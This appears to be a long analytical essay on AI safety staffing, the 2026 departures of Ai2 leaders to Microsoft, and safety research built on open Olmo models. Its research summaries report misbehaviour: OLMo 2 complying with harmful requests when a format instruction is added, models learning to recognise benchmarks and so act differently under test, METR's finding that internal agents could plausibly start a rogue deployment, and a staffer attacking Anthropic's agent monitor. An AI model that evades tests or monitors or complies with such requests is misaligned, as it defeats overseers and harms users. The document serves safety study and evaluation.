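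In 2023 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia models for research. The 16 models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on public data in the same order. Stella Biderman and her co-authors used them to study memorisation, which matters because a model may repeat private information from its training text. They gave a model 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 32. Memorised passages turned up throughout the training data almost as if at random, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the start or the end. Outsiders couldn't have checked this without the published order of the data. Ai2 calls suites like Pythia very useful but points out that language models have changed substantially since 2023.

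Researchers have used the Olmo models to run similar tests on more capable systems. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a flaw in OLMo 2 that standard safety tests miss. The model refuses certain harmful requests when they come alone, but complies about 7 percent of the time if the user adds a harmless instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. Users often add such instructions, so they could trigger the fault by accident. The checkpoint from before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, almost never complied with or without the format instruction, so the fault came from the preference data.

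To find the examples responsible, the two researchers compared patterns of activity inside the earlier checkpoint. They fed it a prompt with its own refusal, then the same prompt with the later checkpoint's harmful answer, and subtracted the first average pattern from the second. They averaged the differences over 150 prompts to get a direction that represents the change from refusing to complying. Then they calculated a similar direction for each of the 378,341 training pairs, from the worse answer to the better one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the first direction, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Some of the matching pairs had the wrong labels, in that the "better" answer complied with a dangerous request and the "worse" one refused.

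A close match doesn't prove that a pair caused the fault, so Xiao and Aranguri repeated the preference training with altered data. Removing 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63 percent, to 2.9 percent. Swapping the labels on the same number cut it by 78 percent, to 1.7 percent. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 for having a language model judge every pair. The researchers write that they chose OLMo 2 because no other recent and competitive open model family came with everything they needed for retraining.

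Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict such problems before training. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for features more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones in Dolci, the preference data Ai2 published with Olmo 3. To check their predictions, they trained one of Meta's Llama models on Dolci. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions matched the actual changes well, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). For behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was only 0.58, perhaps because many of those prompts made up about 0.1 percent of the data.

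Training on Dolci had several effects on the model that no developer would have asked for. The model became more flattering about users' ideas in physics, better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and more inclined towards fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026) reports the fan-fiction effect in Olmo, although the published experiment on it used Llama. The ability to recognise benchmarks is more worrying than the fan fiction, because a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it than afterwards.

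These habits were harder to remove than to find. The team filtered out the fan-fiction examples, but training still increased the behaviour, and they found many more such examples in the data from an earlier training step. They tried to suppress four odd behaviours, but only inventing web links in answers on sensitive subjects fell by a statistically reliable amount. Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with a cheap, simplified version of Olmo 3's first post-training step. Except for refusals, removing the examples that seemed responsible for a behaviour often worked no better than removing examples at random.

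Researchers also use Olmo to check their interpretability tools. A common test is to plant a quirk in a model, such as a habit of mentioning Italian food, and see whether the tool finds it. Researchers who have only a finished model must add the quirk at the end. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints to compare quirks added at the end with quirks mixed into the normal preference data, and concluded that the way a quirk gets into a model strongly affects how well interpretability works. A tool that does well on artificial cases may therefore do worse on a fault like the one in OLMo 2.

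This only partly supports the fourth premise. Nothing suggests that anybody at Ai2 knew about the OLMo 2 flaw, so no departing leader could have taken that knowledge to Microsoft. Outsiders found the flaw in files that Ai2 had already published. A departure threatens future files more than existing ones, because a new leader might keep the preference data private or the lab might stop training large models. Safety researchers need new releases, as Pythia's age shows.

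### When ordinary engineering is safety work

Post-training staff work on usefulness and safety at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues tested Dolci's preference data on two Llama models and two Olmo models. It made the models more accurate overall and less likely to refuse harmless requests, which users would have welcomed, but it also made them less likely to refuse harmful ones. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores and customer complaints would have seen only the improvements.

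The most consistent remedy in their tests was reward shaping, which changes the score a model learns to maximise:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted concept, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. With a plus sign, the same formula rewards a wanted concept, such as refusing a dangerous request. The technique raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in accuracy. Changing λ shifts the balance between refusals and accuracy, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more caution. The person best able to decide may be a post-training specialist who has never worked on a safety team. She could also use the same skill to remove a model's refusals.

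A data engineer may know more about a model's hazards than anyone with "safety" in their title. For OLMo 2's preference data, Ai2 collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade them against several criteria. Ai2 labeled the highest-scoring answer "better" and a random choice from the rest "worse". Suppose nearly all the answers to a dangerous request are refusals, but one model writes a thorough reply and gets the highest score for its thoroughness. The resulting pair would train OLMo 2 to comply with such requests. An engineer who built this system would be well placed to see the risk, if she thought to look. A safety specialist who saw only the finished model would have to work backwards from its behavior, as Xiao and Aranguri did.

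Knowledge can be treated as safety-relevant if losing it would make some harmful behaviour harder to find, understand or prevent. If every engineer's knowledge counted, the premise would be true but useless. By this test, knowing how a lab labels its preference pairs counts, and so does knowing the reason for Ruth's filter. A lab that used the test to decide whom it most needs to keep might put a data engineer near the top of the list.

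### What outsiders can do that company staff cannot

A company's safety staff usually know its models better than any outsider, but their employer sells those models, and they rarely see inside a competitor. METR doesn't have these limitations. It reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Anthropic's staff might have reached this conclusion about their own company, but they couldn't have checked the other three.

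Some of METR's work requires close knowledge of one company's systems. In a March 2026 report, METR describes how a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic later gave six researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

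OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes experience valuable, because when an employee mentions a problem, a good evaluator will know which training log would confirm it and ask to see that log.

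University safety groups have less access to the companies but more freedom to choose their subjects. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a doctoral student and his co-author who have spent years studying where a language model gets its ability to interpret people's beliefs and intentions. They estimate how much each training document influenced a given answer, which they can do only with a model whose training data is public. A company might never pay for such slow work, or might not publish the results if it did.

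### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public count found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 did technical research, and about 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar matters. Sorting the listed organisations by type gives roughly this division:

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI developers | 90 | 20 |
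| Universities | 130 | 55 |
| Government bodies | 50 | 85 |
| Nonprofits and start-ups | 350 | 330 |

On these figures, the largest developers employ only about a tenth of the workforce, which is probably much too low. The count includes only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI and no policy staff at Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) examined the companies' staffing and suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which could mean a few hundred. Olson thought this was alarmingly few compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

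The count also lists one nonprofit twice, leaves out many Chinese groups, and gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, where a member of the centre would have said about 18. More importantly, it covers only organisations that work openly on safety, and many researchers do safety work without describing themselves as safety researchers. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only about 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, a major AI company or a safety funder. So published safety research depends less on a few dozen specialised groups than the headcount suggests.

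The number of technical researchers had been growing by about 21 percent a year, which would put it near 750 in 2026. Organisers of research fellowships in AI safety expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one that year. These newcomers need supervision, but hiring managers report a shortage of senior researchers who can provide it. A small group that loses its only experienced supervisor may be unable to replace her, even if it receives hundreds of applications.

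### Moves from independent groups to companies

Few cases of people leaving independent safety organisations for large AI companies are well documented, and the organisations have said little in public about what happened to the work. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left the government in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. The new administration renamed the institute a few months later and changed its priorities, so it is impossible to separate the effect of her departure from the effects of those changes. Sam Bowman's alignment research group at New York University closed in 2024, when he was already working at Anthropic. The closure is consistent with the concern that small labs lose research capacity when their leaders leave, but a university group can close for other reasons, and its members may have continued the research elsewhere.

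People also move the other way. Beth Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR in 2022, and others have since left the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Barnes said that METR had been struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* This suggests that METR would find it hard to replace an experienced evaluator, but it doesn't show that companies are taking its staff, because a growing organisation can be short of people without losing any.

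No study seems to have measured what AI safety loses when researchers leave small labs. To measure it, someone would have to list a group's tests and projects before a departure, see which it later dropped or delayed, and compare the group with similar ones that had lost nobody. Counting papers and patents, as economists did after scientists died or lost their posts, would miss a safety test that a lab quietly stopped running. There are also so few independent evaluators that even a careful comparison might not be reliable.

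The new access agreements could make such departures more common. Six METR researchers now work in Anthropic's offices, beside people who do similar jobs and are probably better paid, and Anthropic's managers will have plenty of time to judge their work. METR had 31 staff in 2025. At that size, losing all six to Anthropic would remove about a fifth of its people, including those who know most about checking Anthropic from the outside. There is no sign that Anthropic plans to hire them.

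## The Allen Institute for AI after its leaders joined Microsoft

METR still has its six researchers, but in the spring of 2026 Microsoft hired Ai2's former chief executive and the core of its language-model team. Because Ai2 publishes nearly everything it makes, outsiders can compare its work before and after the hiring. The case confirms that one company can take much of a small lab's leadership within a few months. It is less clear whether Ai2 can rebuild, or whether the hiring caused all its difficulties, since some of them began while the whole team was still at Ai2.

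### Ai2 before the departures

Early in 2026 Ai2 had about 200 staff and three well-known families of models. It trains its Olmo language models from scratch. Its Molmo models work with text, images and video. Tülu is a set of post-training methods that Ai2 applies to its own models and other developers'. For Tülu 3, in the autumn of 2024, the team tried to post-train the base version of Meta's Llama 3 better than Meta had. Ali Farhadi, who became Ai2's chief executive in July 2023, counted more than 300 models and other releases, with over 33 million downloads, by the time he left.

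Ai2 was very open about Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues released even the training logs and the text they had collected but not used. They also made smaller samples of the training data, including one of 150 billion tokens, for researchers without the resources to train on the full 6 trillion.

The institute had also just won a five-year, $152 million grant to build open models that scientists can use. The US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia jointly awarded it in August 2025, with Nvidia contributing $77 million (Ai2, 2025). Noah Smith, a senior research director at Ai2 and a professor at the University of Washington, leads the project, which is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the Olmo project, was one of his co-investigators.

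On 5 March 2026, a week before Farhadi's resignation, Ai2 released another language model, with 7 billion parameters, which it trained on 6 trillion tokens using 512 chips. Most language models rely on attention, which lets a model look back at any earlier word but requires a lot of computation on long texts. A recurrent layer instead keeps a running summary that it updates with each new word. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* describes a model with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The model reached the same score as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. Ai2 cautioned that its estimates of how this advantage would grow in larger models were statistically inconclusive. Even so, the result shows that the lab was doing good research just before the departures.

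### Ten people go to Microsoft

Farhadi announced his resignation on 12 March 2026 and left the next day. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was leaving too. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and Hilf doubted that a nonprofit could pay for that.

Later that month Microsoft hired both of them, along with Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who had led the work on Molmo. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington. According to GeekWire, Hajishirzi and Krishna had represented Ai2 the week before at Nvidia's annual conference, where Hajishirzi sat on a panel about the future of open models with Nvidia's chief executive. All four joined the "superintelligence" team of Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired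 from Inflection two years earlier.

By May, GeekWire had named six more former Ai2 researchers at Microsoft: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the group was working on the superintelligence team's main mission and on post-training.

An Ai2 spokesperson called this "a small number of departures", which is fair as a share of the staff, since ten people out of 200 is 5 percent. The share was larger among the people who built Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 paper lists 67 authors, including Farhadi and Hajishirzi, and marks 30 of them as core contributors. Those 30 include all six researchers GeekWire named in May, as well as Nathan Lambert, who left Ai2 in June for reasons of his own. At least seven of the 30 core contributors, or nearly a quarter, had therefore left within eight months of Olmo 3's release.

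Even that figure is only a rough guide to what Ai2 lost, because a junior engineer and a project leader each count as one author. The paper also lists some of the other 23 core contributors at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford or the Mila institute in Montreal, so they were not all in Seattle. GeekWire wrote of "at least" ten people, so its list may be incomplete.

Poznanski was the lead author of olmOCR, a tool that turns PDFs of academic papers into plain text. It gave the Olmo team 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each, and Ettinger and colleagues credit these with making Olmo 3 the first Olmo model that could handle long texts. Ai2 still has the tool and the documents, but Poznanski probably knew best which kinds of PDF the tool garbles, and Ai2 may have lost that knowledge if he didn't share it before he left.

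Ai2 had lost Farhadi to a large company once before. He joined the institute in 2015 and co-founded a company there, Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. He led machine-learning work at Apple, then returned to run Ai2. Lebrecht, who had worked with him at both companies, followed him to the institute. Ai2 got back a leader with several years' experience at Apple. He might return again, but the institute can hardly plan on that.

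### The organiser who went elsewhere

Lambert explained his departure in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. It is the fullest account by anyone who left, and it complicates the story that Microsoft raided a healthy lab.

He had come to Ai2 from Hugging Face in October 2023. In the summer of 2024 he began gathering colleagues to work on what became Tülu 3, then did much the same for the post-training of OLMo 2. Over those projects he sent 40 percent more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 and won an in-house award, "The Cat Herder". He evidently carried much of the team's transactive memory. Ai2 can keep every message he sent, but a new organiser would have to build the same relationships again. He thinks a big success often takes a year of building relationships and setting direction first.

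He also wrote that Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were worth far more than the sum of individual contributions, and that such a run of successes would be incredibly hard to repeat. People leaving a team they loved tend to say such things, so this is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. But he also acknowledged the team's failures. It was slow to respond to the first reasoning models, even though it had used similar methods for Tülu 3, and it released Olmo 3 about five months after its target of June or July 2025.

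After Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, he wrote, it was clear that changes were coming, and he never managed to start another big post-training project. He was one of the lab's most effective organisers, and the people he would have needed were still there for about four months, until Farhadi resigned in March 2026. The departures could have caused this stall only if they began to affect the lab before anyone left.

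That is possible, however, because Farhadi and Hilf had been discussing his exit since about September 2025, and a chief executive who expects to leave may hesitate to commit the institute to a year of expensive work. Other researchers may also have been thinking about their own futures. Microsoft formed its superintelligence team that November, though GeekWire does not report when it first approached anyone at Ai2. Lambert also wrote only about his own projects, and said that many colleagues did great work in spring 2026.

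Lambert did not go to Microsoft or directly to any other company. He nearly took an industry job during his search, but decided to look for a way to keep building open models. He attributed much of his own rise to an earlier round of departures. Senior scientists had joined companies that publish little, leaving what he called a power vacuum, and he and a few others of his generation filled it. He was almost unknown when Ai2 hired him. Somebody equally unknown may be at the institute now, with more room to take charge than a year ago, like the newcomers who entered a field after its star scientist had died.

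### How much of the trouble was money

Ai2 was originally funded by Paul Allen's company Vulcan, and later by his estate. Its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions and publicly launched in August 2025. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire in March that the foundation would stop giving Ai2 an overall annual budget and that Ai2 would have to propose specific projects instead. They expected the foundation to favor practical uses of AI over building open general-purpose models, and said this helped explain why researchers who build models had left.

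GeekWire did not name these people. The foundation replied that Ai2's work and mission would stay the same and that it was still developing its wider strategy. Its other grants are consistent with the reported preference but don't prove it. For example, the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* announces that the foundation is supporting open AI models for biological design there. Allen also founded that institute, which is separate from Ai2. But bioscience is one of the foundation's stated purposes, so it might well have funded this work regardless of its view of Olmo.

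Speaking on the record, Hilf gave a more general reason. He said that open research at extreme scale was extraordinarily expensive, and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace with the technology giants was the best use of philanthropic money. This explains Farhadi's exit quite well, since he wanted to work at that scale.

It doesn't explain why Ai2 would stop making models the size of Olmo 3. According to Hilf, all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 already had full funding when Farhadi left. OMAI alone is worth about $30 million a year, while the final training of Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million. That figure leaves out exploratory work, which Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates is 82 percent of a training effort in some cases. If that were true of Olmo 3, and if the 82 percent referred to computing costs, the whole effort would have cost $2.75 million ÷ 0.18, or about $15 million. Half a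 year of OMAI's money would cover that, though the money also has to pay for much else, including work at several universities.

So the institute could probably afford another Olmo 3 but not to compete with Microsoft. How much that limit matters to a researcher depends on what they want to build. A change in the funder's priorities could also have worried researchers who were willing to work on moderate-sized models, because someone choosing a job in early 2026 would also care about funding in 2028.

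Farhadi would probably have left Ai2 even if Microsoft had not wanted him, since he had long been discussing leaving, and Lambert left without Microsoft's help. The funding changes and the limits of a nonprofit's budget therefore largely explain why people were ready to leave, but not why ten of them joined the same team within about two months. Microsoft seems to be more responsible for the speed of the loss than for the loss itself. If no single company had hired the group, the others might have left one at a time for different employers, or some might have stayed to see what the foundation decided.

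### Who took over

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive. He had also filled in between the departure of the first chief executive, Oren Etzioni, in 2022 and Farhadi's arrival in July 2023. Hilf wanted a permanent successor with scientific depth, experience of running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and admitted that few people have all three. AI Engineer's directory entry *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* still listed Clark as interim head in September 2026, and the news that Ai2 posted from August to November includes no appointment. The previous search also took a long time, so the delay is only weak evidence of a crisis. But a lab that has to propose projects to its main funder would surely find that easier with a leader who expects to stay until they finish.

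Smith stayed as head of the $152 million project. The Olmo team's new research lead, Iz Beltagy, was a member of the original team who returned to Ai2. He said the situation reminded him of the project's beginning, with separate strands of research waiting for somebody to combine them. Olmo 3 lists 67 authors, and Beltagy is not one of them. He presumably knows why the first team made its early choices, but would have to learn the reasons for the recent ones from the logs and from colleagues who were there.

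In May, Ai2 began using a new computing cluster that OMAI had paid for, with chips from Nvidia's B300 generation. The institute didn't disclose the cluster's size, and put more emphasis on sharing what it learned from the machines than on their power. Around the same time, Clark said in an interview published by Ai2 that open models "remain fundamental" and that the next generation of them would come from OMAI. He also wanted more work on AI tools for scientists, robots, and the environment and conservation. All of this work was under way before he took over, so his priorities don't show that the departures changed Ai2's direction. A funder that favors practical work would probably like them too.

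### Would Ai2 still train its own models?

In June 2026 there was a public exchange over whether Ai2 would keep training Olmo models from scratch. It could instead have adapted other developers' models, as it had with Llama for Tülu 3. That change would have mattered a good deal to outside researchers, because a lab that starts from someone else's model usually can't publish the data that model was trained on.

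In October, Ai2 said its next Olmo was already in pretraining. The model combines the attention and recurrent layers of Olmo Hybrid with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's components. This reduces the compute needed to run a large model. Ai2 did not give the model's size or release date.

The institute had also just published Olmo-core 3, a redesigned version of its training software for large models of this kind. Olmo 3's pretraining ran on an earlier version. The release is one of the better signs that the remaining staff understand the software, because rebuilding it before an expensive training run would have been unwise if they didn't. Some of the work may date from before March, though, and the release doesn't show that the resulting model will be good.

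### Smaller models and a wider range of work

Ai2 published four releases in a week starting at the end of November 2026. Neither these releases nor Ai2's other news that autumn included a finished language model as large as Olmo 3. The first two releases are the most useful for comparison because one came from pretraining and the other from post-training.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Purpose | Authors Microsoft hired |
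|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | General use, including long reasoning | 8 of 67 |
| Olmo Hybrid | March 2026 | 7 billion | Test of a new architecture | 5 of 22 |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Study of how models learn | Announcement names no authors |
| DR Tulu 2 | December 2026 | 4 billion | Searching for information and writing answers | Announcement names no authors |

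Olmicro is a set of five hybrid models with the same architecture and training recipe. Ai2 deliberately kept them small, and the largest is about a twelfth of the size of the largest Olmo 3. Ai2 released checkpoints from throughout their training, along with logs and some shorter experiments with the architecture. A student with a few chips can take a half-trained model, change the recipe from that point and see what happens. Few people could do that with a 32-billion-parameter model, even if they had every file.

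DR Tulu 2 is harder to dismiss as a lesser project. It is an agent that answers a question by searching and reading repeatedly, often more than a hundred times. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, usually with paid live web searches. The Ai2 team collected web pages in advance and built practice environments from them, so that the agent could search a local copy. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, this cut search costs in its experiments from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average search wait per attempt from 186 seconds to less than one. The agent did better than any earlier open agent on nine of ten benchmarks, and beat the strongest of them by 9.7 points on average. It also beat an agent built on a 120-billion-parameter model.

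Ai2 ran these tests on its own agent. Even so, somebody connected with Ai2 evidently still had the judgement needed to design practice environments for reinforcement learning, which a lab might expect to lose when its leading post-training people leave. The tests don't show whether Ai2 kept its skill in pretraining. Neither Olmo 3 nor Olmicro comes in a 4-billion-parameter version, so the team presumably began with a model from elsewhere.

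Molmo, which Krishna had led, offers a second check. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* shows three releases with Molmo in their names after he left: a web-browsing agent in April, a model for controlling robots in June and one that predicts how objects will move in July. The April release must have been nearly complete when Microsoft hired him, but he is less likely to have finished the July one. Losing him seems to have had little effect on the pace of Molmo releases, though it may have affected their quality.

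Most of Ai2's other output in the autumn of 2026 concerned particular uses of AI or ways of testing it. Of the nine posts in its *Latest research* from mid-October to mid-November, three are about mapping the planet or simulating its weather, and several introduce benchmarks. One benchmark tests whether a language model can follow changing facts through a long document. Recurrent layers ought to help with this, so the benchmark may well be useful for the next Olmo. Ai2 was also advertising a $159,650 job, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, for a researcher to adapt Olmo to data on individual brain cells and look for patterns in Alzheimer's disease.

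This pattern has at least three possible explanations. The funder's preferences may have led Ai2 to do more applied work. The loss of the Olmo leaders may have left it unable to do anything larger. Or Ai2 may have been between big models, as it was for most of 2025 before Olmo 3 appeared. All three would produce a year of small models, benchmarks and climate tools, so we can't tell them apart by counting releases.

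The new pretraining run is weak evidence that lack of money isn't the main obstacle to large language models at Ai2, because Ai2 started it with a grant that didn't come from Allen's foundation. It is also weak evidence that the remaining staff in Seattle can begin such a project. Whether they can finish it well is still unknown.

### What the remaining staff can rebuild

Ai2 kept an unusually complete written record of Olmo 3, which anyone can download. According to Ai2, Google recently used this record to recreate the training run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with its own software, MaxText, and its own chips. This comes close to the test proposed earlier for the second premise, which was to rebuild a model from the public record alone. Ai2 does not say whether the Google engineers asked it for help, and Google knows as much about training models as any company. But if engineers can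 recreate the run with different software and chips, the record must contain most of what they need.

Writing a new recipe takes more than following an existing one, and the most valuable unwritten knowledge at Ai2 probably comes from that 82 percent of exploratory work. The institute has published some of this work and kept many of the people who took part, including two of the three senior figures listed last on Olmo Hybrid. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) names all 22 Olmo Hybrid authors in its reference list. Olmo Hybrid's first author, William Merrill, and its last, Ashish Sabharwal, are not among the people GeekWire found at Microsoft, but five of the others are. Smith, who stayed, is also an author.

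The next Olmo will therefore be an imperfect test of what Ai2 can do without Groeneveld, Hajishirzi, Lo, Soldaini and Walsh, because it builds on a design they helped to develop before they left. If it turns out well, some of the credit will belong to people at Microsoft, so the model after that would be a better test.

The timing of Olmo 3's successor won't settle much either. On the old schedule, it would have been due in about November 2026, and Ai2 had not announced it by December 1. But the old team, with all its leaders present, had released Olmo 3 about five months after its own target date. A successor released in the spring of 2027 would be no further behind schedule. Only a much longer delay, or a model that disappointed by the standards of its day, would be good evidence that the departures had done lasting harm.

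Size could also be misleading. A mixture-of-experts model can have a very large number of parameters but use only a small part of them on each token, so a new model could have far more parameters than Olmo 3 and still need about the same computing power to run. A comparison would need to cover the model's performance relative to the computing power it uses, and its ranking among open models released at about the same time.

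Benchmarks won't show some of the losses, such as lower visibility. Lambert says people have told him they wouldn't have heard of Ai2 without his writing, which he calls overblown but partly true. A less visible lab attracts fewer applicants and outside users. Ai2 reported in August 2026 that people had downloaded its models and datasets from Hugging Face more than 50 million times since the spring of 2024, but downloads mostly reflect what it made before the departures.

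### Safety research that depends on Olmo

Nobody has reported that Ai2 dropped a safety test or abandoned a line of safety research because Microsoft had hired the person in charge. It may not have happened, or outsiders may not have noticed, since the institute doesn't publish a list of the checks it runs before each release. Even if a published list had grown shorter, it would be hard to tell whether the hiring was the cause, because a new funding process and a new chief executive arrived at almost the same time. There is also no obvious lab to compare Ai2 with, because so few others publish models the way it does.

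The institute is still looking for harmful behaviour. In October it released FairStress, a benchmark that examines how language models defend and explain their decisions about people. FairStress showed differences between demographic groups even where a model's final choices looked fair. This finding is useful to anyone who might use a model to screen job applicants, for example, and a lab can discover it without training a 32-billion-parameter model.

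The outside researchers who found faults in Olmo models are more exposed because they depend on Ai2 to replace OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 as those models age. Olmicro gives them newer checkpoints to study, but its largest model is small and may not show some kinds of bad behaviour. Ai2's announcement also doesn't mention preference data, where researchers found the cause of OLMo 2's harmful answers.

Lambert wrote in his farewell that openly published post-training methods were about as far behind those of the leading companies as they had ever been, and that the gap was growing. He hoped to do something about it himself but wasn't sure he would manage it in 2026. If he is right, researchers who use open models to study how training goes wrong are working on methods that the companies have already moved on from. The gap was a problem before Microsoft hired anyone from Ai2, but several of the people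 best able to narrow it through open research now do post-training at Microsoft.

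## Whether safety gains or loses when researchers move to a large company

The former Olmo developers could do more for safety at Microsoft than they did at Ai2. A small improvement to an assistant with millions of users might prevent more harm than another paper about Olmo. The fifth premise is that gains like this do not make up for what small labs lose. So far Microsoft has given little sign of whether to expect such gains, since its reported aims are compatible with a great deal of safety work or none. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* (2026), the team they joined is developing what Suleyman calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI for areas such as health care, energy and AI companions, and Microsoft also wants to rely less on OpenAI's models.

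Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to track because they tend to announce and explain their moves. Many moved from one large company to another rather than from a small lab, but their experience is still the best available guide to what a researcher from a small lab could expect.

### Stronger models and more chips

At her current lab, Ruth can look inside only models whose weights she can download. If the most capable closed models have a fault that weaker ones lack, she can't trace its cause the way outsiders can with Olmo. She might be able to if she worked for the company that made them.

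In July 2023 OpenAI made one of the most generous offers of this kind. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team soon published an experiment that required retraining GPT-4, which nobody outside the company could do at will. People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model and roughly matched GPT-3.5, but it did worse than it could when trained on correct answers. A university could have tried the same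 method with small open models.

When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had never given the team the share it promised. A researcher who joins a large company for its computing power therefore has reason to ask how much her own team may use and who can take it away.

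Outside researchers also have less need to join a large company than they did in 2023. Six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic, so becoming an employee is no longer the only way to study closed models. Few people have such access, however, and a university group still has no way to retrain a closed model.

### Working where the risk arises

Some safety problems appear only when large numbers of people use a product. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team called Model Policy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she spent her last year leading research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. Some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Unlike an academic writing about the problem, Vallone's team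 could study the company's own models and propose changes to them.

Joe Carlsmith made a similar choice from outside the industry. He had worked since 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much AI safety research, and came to lead the team that examined its assumptions about the risks of powerful AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains that his new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave. He could have published his opinions on that subject from anywhere, but joining the company let him draft text that its staff would use in training.

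Safety work on a product usually serves the business as well. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They saw it partly as a safety method, since it let people teach a system a goal that they could recognise but not write down. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and some critics think the method did more to speed up commercial AI than to make AI safe. It probably did both, and post-training specialists from Ai2 could have the same effect at Microsoft.

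### Methods that travel with people

If a lab's unwritten methods move with its staff, hiring can spread good practice as well as concentrate it. The best-known evidence comes from the semiconductor industry. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) examined which later patents cited important semiconductor inventions, and tracked major patent holders who moved between firms. A citation is a rough sign that one inventor built on another's work, so a cluster of citations near the original inventor suggests that the knowledge spread locally.

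"Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks" (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley, and that engineers' moves between firms influenced how it spread within a region. This agrees with Collins's laser study, in which laboratories learned from people after failing to learn from papers. It also suggests that knowledge would have spread more slowly in Silicon Valley if firms there had not hired each other's staff.

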